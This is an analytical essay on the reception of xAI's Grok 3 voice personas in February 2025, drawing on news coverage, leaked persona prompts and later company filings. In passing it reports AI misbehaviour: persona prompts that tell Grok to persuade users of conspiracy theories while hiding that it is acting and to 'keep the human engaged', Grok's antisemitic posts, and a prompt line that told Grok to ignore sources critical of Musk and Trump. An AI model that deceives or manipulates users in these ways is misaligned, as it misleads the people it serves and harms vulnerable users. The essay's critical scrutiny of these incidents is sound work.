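# How the press and social media received Grok 3's "Unhinged" and sexual voice personas in February 2025

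## What xAI released in February 2025

In late February 2025 the artificial intelligence company xAI added a voice mode to Grok 3, the newest version of its chatbot, so that users could talk to it instead of typing. The voice mode included a menu of personas, named characters that change how the chatbot speaks and what it will say. One of them, Unhinged, swore at users, insulted them and shouted. Another, Sexy, was labeled 18+ and role-played sexual conversation. Whether xAI meant to provoke people and whether it was careless about safety are separate questions that need separate evidence, because a product's rudeness doesn't show how carefully the company planned or tested it.

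Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, left it in 2018, and launched xAI in 2023 to compete with it, according to CBS News' *Musk launches Grok 3 AI chatbot. Here's what to know*. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) described its chatbot as having a "rebellious streak" and promised that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject.

Musk and his engineers presented Grok 3 on Monday 17 February 2025, in a livestream on X, the social network he owns. They opened with test scores, a new data centre and the wish for a chatbot that did not have to be politically correct, according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025). Musk called this "maximally truth-seeking", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Elon Musk’s xAI Introduces Grok-3 AI Chatbot*. This aim concerns the content of the chatbot's answers, not its tone of voice.

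Grok 3 launched without its voice mode. Musk wrote that it was "still a little patchy" and would probably follow in about a week, Axios reported. Deseret News (2025) quoted his promise that it would feel "like you're talking to a person".

### The voice mode and its personas

The delay lasted about a week, as expected. By 24 February subscribers were recording their conversations, and a promotional post on X invited people to try the feature. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition* lists Storyteller, Romantic, Meditation, Conspiracy, Unlicensed Therapist, Grok Doc and Professor alongside Unhinged and Sexy. Users could also create custom characters.

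Many of these personas were tame, such as Storyteller and Professor, which took a more academic tone. TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point* reported that Conspiracy focused on Sasquatch and alien abductions, and warned that Unlicensed Therapist could give people misleading or unhelpful advice. Sexy went well past flirtation, and The Decoder compared it to a phone sex operator. Unhinged routinely used vulgar language and tried to humiliate the user.

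All of the characters spoke with the same voice, a female one, as both heise online's *Grok 3 offers voice mode especially for phone sex and conspiracy stories* and Techzine's *Grok curses and screams as uncensored ChatGPT alternative* noted. So a user who switched from Meditation to Unhinged heard the same speaker with a different script and a different delivery. (The English edition of heise online, translated from German, lists a "confused" style that turns constantly vulgar. This is almost certainly Unhinged.)

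Users had to select Unhinged from a menu, so those who heard it swear had normally asked for it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays* later recounted a March 2025 post in which Grok's X account told users to open the app, go to the voice mode settings and pick "Unhinged" from the list of personalities. The post also advertised "shouting and cursing". The chatbot answers users from the same account and may have written the post itself, so the wording is weak evidence of what xAI's staff intended, though the menu path is less open to doubt.

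The voice mode required a paid subscription, either Premium+ on X or xAI's own SuperGrok, and ran only in the iPhone app, The Decoder reported. Premium+ cost $22 a month on launch day, and X raised the price to $40 within hours. Typed conversation with Grok 3 was meanwhile free to everyone for what xAI called a limited time, "until the servers melt". In a consumer FAQ dated 12 May, xAI (2025) still offered speech only on Apple's devices, with Android to come "soon".

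### How one model plays several characters

A developer can offer nine personas with a single chatbot, usually by writing a different system prompt for each one. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

Grok runs on a language model, a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. The model adds a word or part of one, then repeats the process with the lengthened text. The developer's software puts the system prompt at the top of the text and the user's words below it, and the model's continuation is the reply. On each later turn, the software sends the system prompt again, followed by the conversation so far, so its instructions affect every reply.

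If a user says "I can't sleep", the model's likely reply depends on the text above that line. A description of a gentle meditation guide makes a breathing exercise likely, while a description of a foul-mouthed comic who despises the caller makes mockery more likely. The model's trained weights are the same in both cases. A custom character can work the same way, with the user's description added to the developer's instructions or replacing part of them.

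In the same week as the voice release, users noticed that somebody had added an instruction to the system prompt of the typed version of Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok then stopped using such sources. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and that the company reversed the change once people pointed it out. Developers can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly this way because adding or removing a line in the system prompt requires no retraining.

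Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes Grok's voice personalities as a way to tailor "tone and style", but instructions about tone can also change the substance of what Grok says. In July 2025, after Grok had posted hateful material on X, its account partly blamed an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, in an explanation reproduced by Willison (2025). The account said this instruction had led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, even when they contained hate speech.

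Developers limit what a prompt can do with guardrails, meaning training, instructions and filters that stop a model from producing certain content. A model trained firmly enough to refuse sexual role-play will mostly refuse a prompt that asks for it. For Sexy to work, xAI needed both a suitable character description and guardrails loose enough to allow sexual role-play.

It is not clear how loose Grok's content limits were in its ordinary text mode. CBS News reported that Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team, tried Grok 3 at launch and found it "overly sensitive" to ethical issues. This was one person's brief test of typed conversation, but it is consistent with the idea that Unhinged and Sexy talked as they did because of something xAI added for the personas, and not because Grok 3 talked that way by default.

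xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company's written announcement of 19 February, covers reasoning, benchmark scores and a search tool but does not mention voice. xAI does not appear to have published a technical description of the voice system since. The company let users see its typed chatbot's system prompt, and some persona prompts came to light later, but several parts of the voice system's design remain unknown.

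The largest gap in the public record is how Grok produces speech. In one common design, one program turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. In another design, a single model takes in and produces audio directly. A basic text-to-speech program tends to pronounce a row of capital A's rather than scream it, so a convincing scream needs either a very expressive speech program or a model that generates audio directly. There is no public information on which design xAI used, whether it gave the model extra training for particular personas, what filters (if any) checked the spoken output, or what allowed a persona to end a call.

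### Where "Unhinged" came from

Musk teased an "Unhinged" mode for Grok in an April 2024 post, well over half a year before the voice mode arrived. By December, a free version of the chatbot offered humorous replies through an "Unhinged Fun" mode, according to MediaPost's *xAI Launches Grok App, Teases 'Unhinged Mode'*, a January 2025 trade report.

That month the technology site TechCrunch noticed that xAI's FAQ described a coming "Unhinged Mode". Its answers were "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", in the wording that MediaPost took from TechCrunch, and would resemble those of "an amateur stand-up comic who is still learning the craft". The description was still there on 24 February, the day of the promotional post for the voice mode, when Nolan quoted its key phrase from the FAQ page.

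xAI had stated in writing that offensive answers were a goal at least several weeks before anyone heard Grok speak them. But the announcement covered only part of what xAI released. Its comparison to a bad comic implies bad jokes, and nothing in the quoted wording hints at prolonged screaming, insults aimed at the user, or a chatbot that ends the call. It doesn't cover the Sexy persona either.

xAI later softened the text. In the May 2025 version, xAI kept the learner comedian but wrote that a user "could instruct Grok to be 'unhinged'", which "may result in" replies that are "sometimes" offensive. The same passage offers a joking uncle and a wizard as other examples and tells users that they direct the interaction. The offence has gone from being the purpose of a mode to being a possible result of a user's choice. For what xAI had in mind in February, the earlier wording is the better guide,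 because it was the one on the website at the time.

### Riley Goodside's recording

Most people who heard Unhinged in its first days heard it secondhand. One recording spread widely after Riley Goodside, an AI researcher known for testing how language models respond to unusual instructions, posted it on X on 24 February.

Goodside had selected Unhinged. His caption says the persona let out an "inhuman 30-second scream" after "repeated, interrupting requests to yell louder". It then insulted him and hung up.

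Retellings tended to mention Goodside's interruptions but omit his requests for shouting. The Decoder wrote that he repeatedly interrupted the AI and that it responded with the scream. TechRadar reproduced the full caption, but its own account describes the chatbot growing frustrated until it "finally snaps", which gives the impression that it lost its temper with a rude user. The caption suggests that Goodside asked for shouting from a persona designed to shout, and that it shouted more as he kept asking.

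The scream is therefore good evidence of what the persona would do on request, but poor evidence that Grok was out of control. The insult is unsurprising because Unhinged was meant to insult users. The hang-up is harder to explain because, judging by his caption, Goodside had not asked for it. xAI may have given the persona a way to end calls, either as a joke or to deal with callers who would not stop. The connection may also have happened to fail at that moment. Without a description of the system from xAI, outsiders cannot tell whether the hang-up was a planned feature or an accident.

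### What ChatGPT's voice mode did

OpenAI had tested ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, the obvious comparison, with selected users for months before its general release. According to TechRadar, ChatGPT kept a neutral, controlled manner and let people interrupt it, while Grok might respond aggressively. Other large developers also built in restrictions. heise online mentions limits on the choice of voices, checks against the use of copyrighted material, and measures against misuse.

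ChatGPT could also scream. Al-Sibai, in *It Turns Out ChatGPT's Voice Mode Can Scream*, describes a 2024 clip in which a user asks it to scream. ChatGPT first declines, saying aloud that it is "just text-based". Asked again, it gives a short yowl. When the user asks for a longer one, it cheerfully agrees and screams again.

This looks different from Goodside's recording only in degree. Both chatbots screamed because somebody asked, and both went further when pressed. ChatGPT made a token refusal, stayed friendly and did not insult anybody. But its user was talking to an ordinary assistant, while Goodside had picked a character designed to be abusive, so Grok's Professor would have been a fairer comparison.

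The two companies differed more clearly over voices that shout at the user, which OpenAI treated as a fault and xAI offered to paying subscribers. During testing, OpenAI's model had once shouted "no!" at a tester in an imitation of the tester's own voice. OpenAI disclosed the incident in its report on the model's risks, Al-Sibai notes, and had fixed most problems of this kind by the final release, according to The Decoder.

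## What reporters and social-media users said

Most news articles about Grok's personas described them, often with a joke, and passed little judgment on xAI. A few concluded that Musk wanted to provoke people. Only heise online said outright that xAI had built in few safeguards. Individual reactions ranged from laughter to unease, and no survey appears to have measured how common each was.

### How the story spread

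Musk advertised the voice mode on X on 24 February without mentioning the personas. He wrote "Try Grok voice conversation mode!" and added only that it required a subscription. *Elon Musk's XAI Upgrades Grok 3 to Talk to You* (Kumar, 2025) reproduced the post the same day and didn't mention the personas either. It called the feature "seamless and quick" and its manner friendly, and told readers it was free for everyone, although Musk had written that it required a subscription. In the TechRadar article, Eric Hal Schwartz remarked that the official promotions gave no hint of how aggressive the chatbot could be.

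TechRadar, The Decoder and Techzine all described Goodside's recording of the scream, which was posted on the same day as Musk's advertisement. Two Ukrainian outlets also described it, in AIN's *xAI releses an 'unhinged' voice mode for Grok 3* (2025) and Mezha.Media's *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot can now scream, swear, and mimic erotic conversations*. Techzine and the Ukrainian outlets credited the technology site Ars Technica for the news. All five articles therefore rely on a single observation of the scream, by a user who had asked for shouting. None describes its own writer's conversation with Unhinged.

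The same caution applies to the complaints about quality. Techzine wrote that in tests the voice mode often repeated itself and got stuck in loops, "almost as if rehashing pre-programmed talking points", and that it was much less fluid than ChatGPT's. Mezha.Media made the same complaints in the same order, also near the end of its article. Neither outlet said who ran the tests. Since both credited Ars Technica, they were probably passing on one set of tests rather than independently confirming each other.

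Some outlets got details wrong. On 26 February, AIN merged the Unhinged and Sexy personas, describing a single "unhinged" personality that could scream, swear, insult the user and role-play sexual scenarios. Other outlets changed Unhinged's name. Techzine called it "disconnected" and "detached", and Mezha.Media called it "unrestrained", presumably because the word had been translated into another language and then back into English.

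heise online did not mention Goodside's recording at all. Its article concentrates on Sexy and on the conspiracy persona, and it says only that the voice mode "apparently" allowed phone sex, which doesn't read like the account of someone who had tried it. It also reported in one paragraph that premium subscribers got the voice mode, and in another that Grok 3 was free with the voice mode included.

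### What the press made of the personas

TechRadar commented the most on whether the personas were a good idea. Its headline called the voice mode's unhinged behavior "the point", on the grounds that the personas fitted Musk's complaints about sanitized and politically correct rivals. Schwartz was skeptical. He joked that the hang-up was no masterpiece of customer service, and noted that xAI's permissive approach seemed not to cover claims about its own chief executive, probably a criticism of the system prompt change concerning Musk and Trump.

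He worried mostly about the quieter personas. Besides the risk of bad advice from Unlicensed Therapist, he thought that a chatbot which openly encouraged conspiracy theories "could go off the rails quickly", and he said Sexy raised an ethical discussion that few people expected to have about a mainstream AI product. These were predictions, and the article cites no user who came to harm. Conspiracy's Sasquatch stories are also among the most harmless conspiracy theories. The worry is more serious if users could steer the persona toward vaccines or elections, but the article doesn't report anyone trying.

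Techzine took a similar view of Musk's motives, calling the voice mode provocative, "which is probably exactly what Musk wants to achieve with it". The Decoder saw the release as the next step after largely uncensored image generation on X and minimal restrictions on Grok's text. Mezha.Media traced it to Musk's original idea of an alternative to ChatGPT. All these interpretations are based on Musk's public statements and xAI's earlier products. None of the articles quotes anyone at xAI explaining why the company made the personas.

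Some coverage was mildly favorable. Techzine wrote that Grok was probably the first voice chatbot of its kind to come officially from a technology company, and that earlier ones had been hacks or open-source projects. Mezha.Media called it "an interesting experiment". It also reported that the musician Sean Lennon had used the custom character option to make Grok play Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical superintelligent AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Lennon seems to have been playing with the feature rather than protesting against it.

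Nearly every outlet contrasted xAI with its largest competitor, OpenAI, which did not allow sexual role-play in ChatGPT's voice mode. But OpenAI was already moving some way in xAI's direction. Techzine and Mezha.Media noted that it had recently relaxed its rules so that ChatGPT could write some erotic text. AIN reported that it was also changing how it trained its models so that they would refuse fewer topics. The reporters' claim that xAI was doing the opposite of its competitors was therefore truer of speech than of text.

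Schwartz also asked how much of the voice mode was useful and how much was "pure spectacle". Reporters could not really answer him. The complaints about loops suggest that the personas became tiresome after a few minutes. But a subscriber who wanted a bedtime story from Storyteller had different needs from one who wanted to hear a computer swear, and reporters wrote almost nothing about how well the ordinary personas worked.

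### Who made claims about safety

Reporters rarely wrote that xAI took too few precautions with Grok 3, which would be a claim about safety. Saying that the chatbot swears, or that xAI wants it to swear, is not a safety claim.

heise online made it most directly. According to its article, Musk had set xAI the target of building in no guardrails or extremely few, which is why the voice mode could moan and swear. It went on to say that there were "obviously only a few security measures", as with Grok's typed chatbot and image generator, and gave as an example that people could use Grok to generate videos of Trump kissing Musk's feet. (The English text is a translation, so "obviously" may be stronger than the German.)

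The argument is that what Grok would say shows which safeguards xAI had left out. This is reasonable for sexual and abusive language, since Sexy and Unhinged depended on loose guardrails. It is weaker for the other safeguards that heise online attributes to xAI's competitors. One is a limited selection of voices, but the article says Grok had only one voice. Another is a check against the use of copyrighted material, and the article doesn't say whether Grok had one. The Trump video concerns a different feature, and the objection to it is political mockery or deception. The article shows that xAI permitted things its competitors blocked, but it doesn't report what xAI tested before release.

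Mezha.Media wrote that xAI "doesn't seem to care about restrictions on adult content", and its evidence was the existence of the Sexy persona. But xAI labeled the persona 18+ and put it behind a subscription, so it had made at least some decision about adult content. The article does not cover whether the label kept children out.

After describing Unhinged, The Decoder wrote "In contrast" and described OpenAI's months of testing. This could suggest that xAI skipped such testing, but the article doesn't say so or report how long xAI tested its voice mode or with whom. TechRadar wrote that xAI seemed to have programmed Grok with a philosophy opposite to its competitors' strict guidelines. That describes a content policy, which a company could choose with or without careful testing.

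### Musk and Joe Rogan try it out

The best-documented reaction from anyone who used the personas is laughter, during Musk's interview with the podcast host Joe Rogan. The three-hour interview, released by 28 February, began with the two of them playing with Grok. Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan and Elon Musk start off JRE episode having a laugh* reports that they used Musk's phone and had started before the recording did. Musk was demonstrating the personas to one of the largest podcast audiences in the world four days after a promotional post that didn't mention them.

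Rogan did complain that when they asked Sexy for a tour of Fort Knox, the American gold depository, it was "flirting the entire time" and kept suggesting places to sneak off to. Sportskeeda wrote that he seemed dissatisfied. His complaint is a small piece of evidence on Schwartz's question about usefulness, because the instruction to flirt got in the way of the request. For a comedian, though, the flirting may be more useful than the tour.

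Rogan went on to call Grok "a dirty AI" and "a real problem", and told Musk that it was leading people into "weirder and weirder times". Earnshaw (2025), in *Elon Musk makes bizarre sex robots claim in new Joe Rogan podcast*, presents the first of these remarks as a joke, though out of context they could all pass for criticism of xAI. The conversation moved on cheerfully to sex robots, which Musk expected to be on sale in probably less than five years. Rogan's amusement is evidence of how one user reacted, but he was hardly a typical listener. He was a friendly host who had praised Musk while endorsing Trump after Musk's previous appearance.

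Most outlets that covered the interview treated the personas as a minor detail. HotAir's *Some Highlights From Joe Rogan's Interview With Elon Musk* (2025), from a conservative American political site, mentioned them in part of one sentence, saying that the pair "have fun" with a "sassy, unhinged version of Grok", in a list that also included memecoins and Social Security. Earnshaw's article, published on 4 March, took its headline from the sex robots. Sportskeeda conflated Unhinged and Sexy, as AIN had, and seems to have thought that Rogan invented the name "sexy mode" because of the attractive voice, although xAI had put that label on the menu.

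### Was horror the typical reaction?

On 27 February, Andrew Fenton, a columnist at the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph, made the boldest generalization about the reception, but the reactions on record do not support it.

The investor Deedy Das urged people on social media to try Grok 3's Sexy persona and said he could not believe that xAI had shipped it. Disbelief can express shock or delight, but his invitation to try the product suggests he probably wasn't simply horrified. His reaction shows that he thought a large company would normally hold such a feature back, but it is not a finding about xAI's safety work.

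Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher best known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, comes closer to what Fenton described. He called the scream "eldritch", meaning weird and sinister. The word describes a noise and isn't clearly a warning about AI, even from him. A developer with excellent safety testing could have released a chatbot that made the same noise.

Goodside's caption is similar. He used a strong word, "inhuman", but passed no judgment on xAI or its product. TechRadar called the scream "horror-movie-worthy", which points to another problem with Fenton's claim. People pay to watch horror films, and a listener can find a sound horrible, enjoy it, and send it to a friend. Counting everyone who used a frightening word as horrified would include those listeners.

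These posts, together with Rogan's laughter and Lennon's basilisk remark, suggest a mixture of amusement, astonishment and unease. They don't show that amusement was typical either, because almost all of them come from well-known people and journalists tend to pick the most quotable posts. Fenton may have read many more posts than the few that articles preserved. His column also reported dangerous answers from Grok, and alarm about those would differ from dislike of a persona's voice.

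Subscribers who picked Unhinged from the menu probably had more taste for it than the average person. Everyone else heard a clip of its most extreme moment, often with a caption or an article about how strange it was. Horror could have been common among people who heard the clips and rare among subscribers who chose the voice, and a poll would have missed this difference unless it separated the two groups.

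## Whether the personas show deliberate provocation

Reporters who thought in February 2025 that Musk was trying to provoke people relied mostly on his public remarks. Better evidence has appeared since, and it largely supports their view of Unhinged. There is less evidence that Sexy was meant to provoke, and it remains unclear whether anyone planned the scream.

Deliberate provocation here means offensive behavior that a developer specifies, labels and promotes, as opposed to offensive behavior it fails to prevent. Grok 3 had such a failure within days of its launch, when it told users that Musk and Trump both deserved the death penalty. Nolan reported that Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said xAI had patched it. The answer was arguably more offensive than anything Unhinged said to Goodside, but xAI had not advertised it or put it on a menu.

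The case that xAI provoked people on purpose needs four premises:

1. xAI instructed Grok to be offensive in these personas.
2. It told users what they were choosing.
3. It encouraged people to use the personas.
4. What users heard was what xAI had asked for, not a malfunction.

xAI named one persona "Unhinged," and its FAQ had already said that unhinged answers were meant to offend. It labeled the other persona, "Sexy," 18+, which warns of adult content rather than offense. People who pick Sexy presumably want a sexual conversation, and those most likely to object are onlookers. Sexy is therefore a provocation only if xAI released it partly to annoy those onlookers, and the company has not said that it did.

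Musk promoted the personas inconsistently at first, leaving them out of his advertisement for the voice mode, but he became much more direct after the Rogan interview. IBTimes UK described a clip that circulated in December 2025, in which he recommended Grok's "epic vulgar roast" as party entertainment and said users could keep telling it to be more vulgar. In another post, he wrote that people who hadn't tried the unhinged voice mode were "missing out". These later endorsements don't prove what he wanted in February 2025, but he had also teased an unhinged mode in April 2024, so he probably wanted the same thing in between.

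The clip also suggests a motive of making party guests laugh, which is different from wanting to outrage journalists or political opponents. But the definition doesn't require outrage, so it would still cover a comedian who deliberately insults the front row, even if everyone enjoys it.

### The prompts on Grok's website

The most direct evidence that xAI specified offensive behavior came six months after the release. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that anyone could find the system prompts for Grok's characters on its website, including those for a doctor, a therapist and Ani, a romantic anime character. The OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, dates the exposure to 18 August.

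One prompt described a "crazy conspiracist" with an "ELEVATED and WILD voice" who spends their time on the message board 4chan, watches videos from the conspiracy broadcaster Infowars and distrusts everything. According to the prompt, most people would call this character a lunatic, but the character sincerely believes they are right. The prompt also instructed the model to ask follow-up questions to "keep the human engaged". 404 Media added that xAI had told the persona to convince users that theories such as a secret global cabal were true. That goes well beyond the Sasquatch stories that reporters heard about in February. The instruction to believe sincerely also implies that the model should not let the user know that the part is a joke.

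The "unhinged comedian" prompt, which Social Media Today reproduced with the swearing masked, was cruder and mostly in capitals. It instructed the model to give insane answers and crazy ideas, included some sexual examples, and told it to do "whatever it takes to surprise the human". The developer therefore appears to have intended the chatbot to be provocative, rather than merely neglected to restrain it.

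It is unclear whether Unhinged used the same prompt in February. The August characters resemble those on February's menu, which already had Conspiracy, Unhinged, Grok Doc and Unlicensed Therapist, so xAI may well have reused its text. But Social Media Today took the conspiracist and the comedian to be future additions to xAI's animated companions, which included Ani, and wrote that the company hadn't released them. The site may have overlooked the voice personas, or xAI may have written new prompts for the companions.

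The comedian persona also exists in a second version with quite different wording. Mintlify's *Grok Personas*, an undated collection of prompts that xAI did not publish itself, describes Grok as a "no-holds-barred comedian" who keeps the user laughing. If both texts are genuine, someone at xAI rewrote the character or kept two versions of it.

xAI's official prompt archive is little help here. The company began publishing prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub only in May 2025, according to the statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an index entry for the archive, describes it as covering the chat assistant and the bot that answers on X.

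By August, xAI had written instructions that demanded offensive behavior from a character like Unhinged, and it had publicly announced the same aim before February. The February prompt therefore probably asked for something similar, though nobody outside the company can quote its wording with confidence.

### Was the scream planned?

Even an instruction to be wild wouldn't show that anyone planned the 30-second scream, because a system prompt describes a character in a few lines and the model generates the rest. The comedian lines that Social Media Today reproduced contain nothing about screaming, insulting the user or ending a call.

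Voice models can also behave strangely without being asked to. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), its report on the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode, cites the shouted "No!" from testing as an example of a rare fault in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

GPT-4o handles incoming and outgoing audio in a single neural network, so it can mistakenly continue speaking in the user's voice. OpenAI responded by training the model on a set of approved voices and adding a separate classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks and blocks the output if it doesn't match an approved one.

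This is speculation, but if Grok's voice worked in a similar way, the scream could have built up without a plan. Each time Goodside asked for more volume, the conversation would have already included the previous shout, and the obvious continuation would have been a louder one. The scream's length may have been a fault, like the loops Techzine reported.

Musk had warned that the voice mode might have faults, and he did not promise that every sound it made would be intentional. Axios reported that before its release he called it both "patchy" and "awesome". Swipe Insight's *Grok Launches Voice Assistant Mode* (2025) reports that he presented the released version as an early test that might contain bugs.

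On the other hand, Goodside had asked for louder shouting. In the December clip, Musk presented escalation on request as part of the fun, although he was talking about vulgarity, not volume. xAI also doesn't appear to have called the scream a bug.

The hang-up may also have been an automatic safety measure rather than part of the character's act. OpenAI's system card describes a safeguard that ends a conversation when the model drifts into an unapproved voice. If xAI had built a similar safeguard, the scream might have triggered it, but there is no evidence that xAI built one.

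xAI most likely wanted a loud and abusive character and left the details to the model. If so, xAI asked for this type of behavior, but the scream's length and "inhuman" quality may have surprised the developers as much as anyone. So the fourth premise holds for the swearing and insults, which Unhinged produced by default, but is unproven for the scream.

### How Grok 3 answered without a persona

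The personas are a poor guide to the rest of Grok 3. Musk had promised a chatbot that was "based", slang for speaking one's mind without caring what others think. Axios spent a day putting contentious questions to the typed chatbot and reported in its *AI+* newsletter (2025), two days after the launch, that Grok sometimes used edgier wording but was "largely mainstream".

Grok answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that the American constitution guarantees birthright citizenship. It said diversity programs are not inherently racist but can become so in practice if they prioritize outcomes by race alone. It gave several perspectives on whether transgender women are women, while ChatGPT simply said yes. Grok differed from other chatbots mainly in that it seemed readier to treat conspiracy theories as legitimate subjects of debate.

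Musk promoted Grok before the launch by posting an excerpt in which it called the technology news site The Information "garbage". When Axios asked about the same site from a test account, Grok called it a "solid source" for readers who don't mind the paywall, but said it had some hype and bias. Chatbots' answers vary from one run to the next, so both could be genuine, but Musk chose to publicize the rude one.

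Nolan reported that Grok also criticized its owner, answering when Fortune asked that Musk "amplifies disinformation". If xAI wanted the whole chatbot to provoke Musk's critics, it had made little progress.

These tests count against the broad claim that Grok 3 as a whole was provocative by design. They slightly strengthen the narrower claim that Unhinged was, because, like Karpathy's brief test at launch, they suggest that the abuse came from something xAI had added.

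### The errors xAI reversed and the personas it kept

xAI publicly disowned some of Grok's behavior in 2025. In February, Babuschkin blamed the instruction protecting Musk and Trump on a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said that Musk had not been involved.

For several hours in May, Grok answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt that violated its "internal policies and core values", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that the explanation matched the one xAI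 had given in February.

The July incident was worse and fits the pattern less well. Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and produced a stream of antisemitic stereotypes, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts. In an explanation that Willison reproduced, Grok's account called the responses "undesired" and listed the prompt lines responsible. They included the line about following a user's tone, one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another asking for engaging replies. Musk attributed the incident to Grok being too eager to please and open to manipulation by users, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

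This time the account did not blame a rogue employee. Someone had written a prompt line inviting offensive output, and the company then rejected the output that resulted. Willison noticed that the line was missing from xAI's published prompt history, two months after the company had promised to publish its prompts. A developer can ask for offensiveness in general and still be dismayed by a particular result, which is one more reason not to treat the scream as planned.

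By this account, the attempt to be engaging had led Grok to ignore its core values. A month later, the conspiracist prompt appeared on the website, and it also included an instruction to keep the human engaged. Either xAI had not applied the lesson to that persona or the prompt was old.

xAI treated the voice personas quite differently. Tesla began putting Grok into its cars in July 2025, shortly after the Hitler posts, with personalities that range from "Storyteller" to "Unhinged", according to BroBible's *‘WARNING Parents’: Kids Debate Messi Vs. Ronaldo In A Tesla*. xAI was still offering the personas in January 2026. If it had regarded Unhinged as a mistake, it could have taken the entry off the menu at any time.

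This is good evidence that xAI still wanted Unhinged. The contrast with the February and May incidents is more limited evidence, because blaming an error is an easy way to deflect a scandal and outsiders have only xAI's word for how those changes happened. The personas caused no comparable scandal, so the company was never under the same pressure to apologize for them.

### What SpaceX told investors

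The closest thing to an official assessment of the personas appears to be a paragraph written for investors. On 20 May 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had by then absorbed his AI business, disclosed its plan to sell shares to the public (Fortune, *SpaceX finally files IPO*, 2026).

SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, lists "Unhinged" Voice Mode among features "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs". The company describes such modes as "harsher than our standard offerings" and warns of "heightened risks", including explicit content, misinformation, and material that people could see as harassing or abusive. It says the modes are meant to give users more flexibility and control.

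With the phrase "designed to generate," SpaceX described the intent behind the mode about as plainly as companies do. PC Gamer, which found the same sentence in the original filing, noted that the law requires companies to disclose such risks accurately. But the wording is gentler than that of the January 2025 FAQ, SpaceX was describing the mode more than a year after its release, and the paragraph doesn't name the Sexy persona.

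SpaceX lists what might go wrong but reports no tests of how often Unhinged goes further than a user asked, or of what happens when somebody keeps interrupting it. The company's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (SpaceXSI, 2026), posted on xAI's website in October, gives the latest voice model 97% on a benchmark of how naturally it handles pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. That score measures conversational skill in a much later model, so it can't explain what happened when Goodside kept interrupting Unhinged.

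## Whether the personas show weak safety practice

Whether xAI was careless about safety depends partly on what "safety" means, and commentators who linked the personas to weak guardrails used the word loosely. It can mean limiting offensive and sexual content, protecting children and vulnerable adults, or preventing severe misuse, such as getting help with a weapon or a major cyberattack.

The personas show directly that xAI allowed offensive and sexual content that OpenAI blocked. But when an adult asks a chatbot to swear and it does, it is hard to say who is harmed. Whether this permissive content policy is also a safety problem depends on who else can use the personas and what else the model will do.

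On child safety, the personas themselves show only that xAI needed to keep children from using them. The 18+ label by itself was not an age check. In February 2025 users also needed an iPhone and a subscription, which would have kept out many children, but not a subscriber's child who borrowed the parent's phone. xAI does not appear to have said what other safeguards, if any, kept children from using the "Sexy" persona.

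The quieter personas that Schwartz singled out in TechRadar are the bigger worry for vulnerable adults. An age limit does not protect an adult with paranoid beliefs who takes "Conspiracy" seriously, or a distressed adult who confides in "Unlicensed Therapist."

The personas provide almost no evidence about severe misuse. An instruction to be outrageous might also make a model more likely to help with something dangerous. Testing this would require giving Grok the same dangerous requests with and without the persona and comparing how often it refused. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Grok 3.

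### Adults who asked for it

The personas alone don't prove carelessness, because a developer can allow sexual role-play and still train its model to refuse weapons requests, with separate filters to catch what the training misses. Those filters look for particular topics, so they should work whether or not the chatbot is swearing. An adult who pays for a subscription and picks a character marked 18+ from a menu has also chosen to hear this content.

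OpenAI accepted much of this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the company was already considering a mode for adults in February 2025, the same month as the Grok personas. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate erotica with ChatGPT. The title of Nolan (2025), *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, quotes his description of the policy.

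A year and a half after xAI released Sexy, its largest competitor, OpenAI, still had no equivalent. OpenAI planned to allow erotic content in ChatGPT in December 2025, postponed the feature to the first quarter of 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper column Crítica, reported that in September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT's usual restrictions still applied.

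Some of OpenAI's reasons have little to do with safety. Investors thought the feature would earn too little to justify the damage to the company's reputation. But The Next Web described two technical problems that weaken the adult-choice reply. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. And OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages was wrong about roughly one user in ten. If it made that error equally often for teenagers and adults, it would let in about one in ten teenagers who tried.

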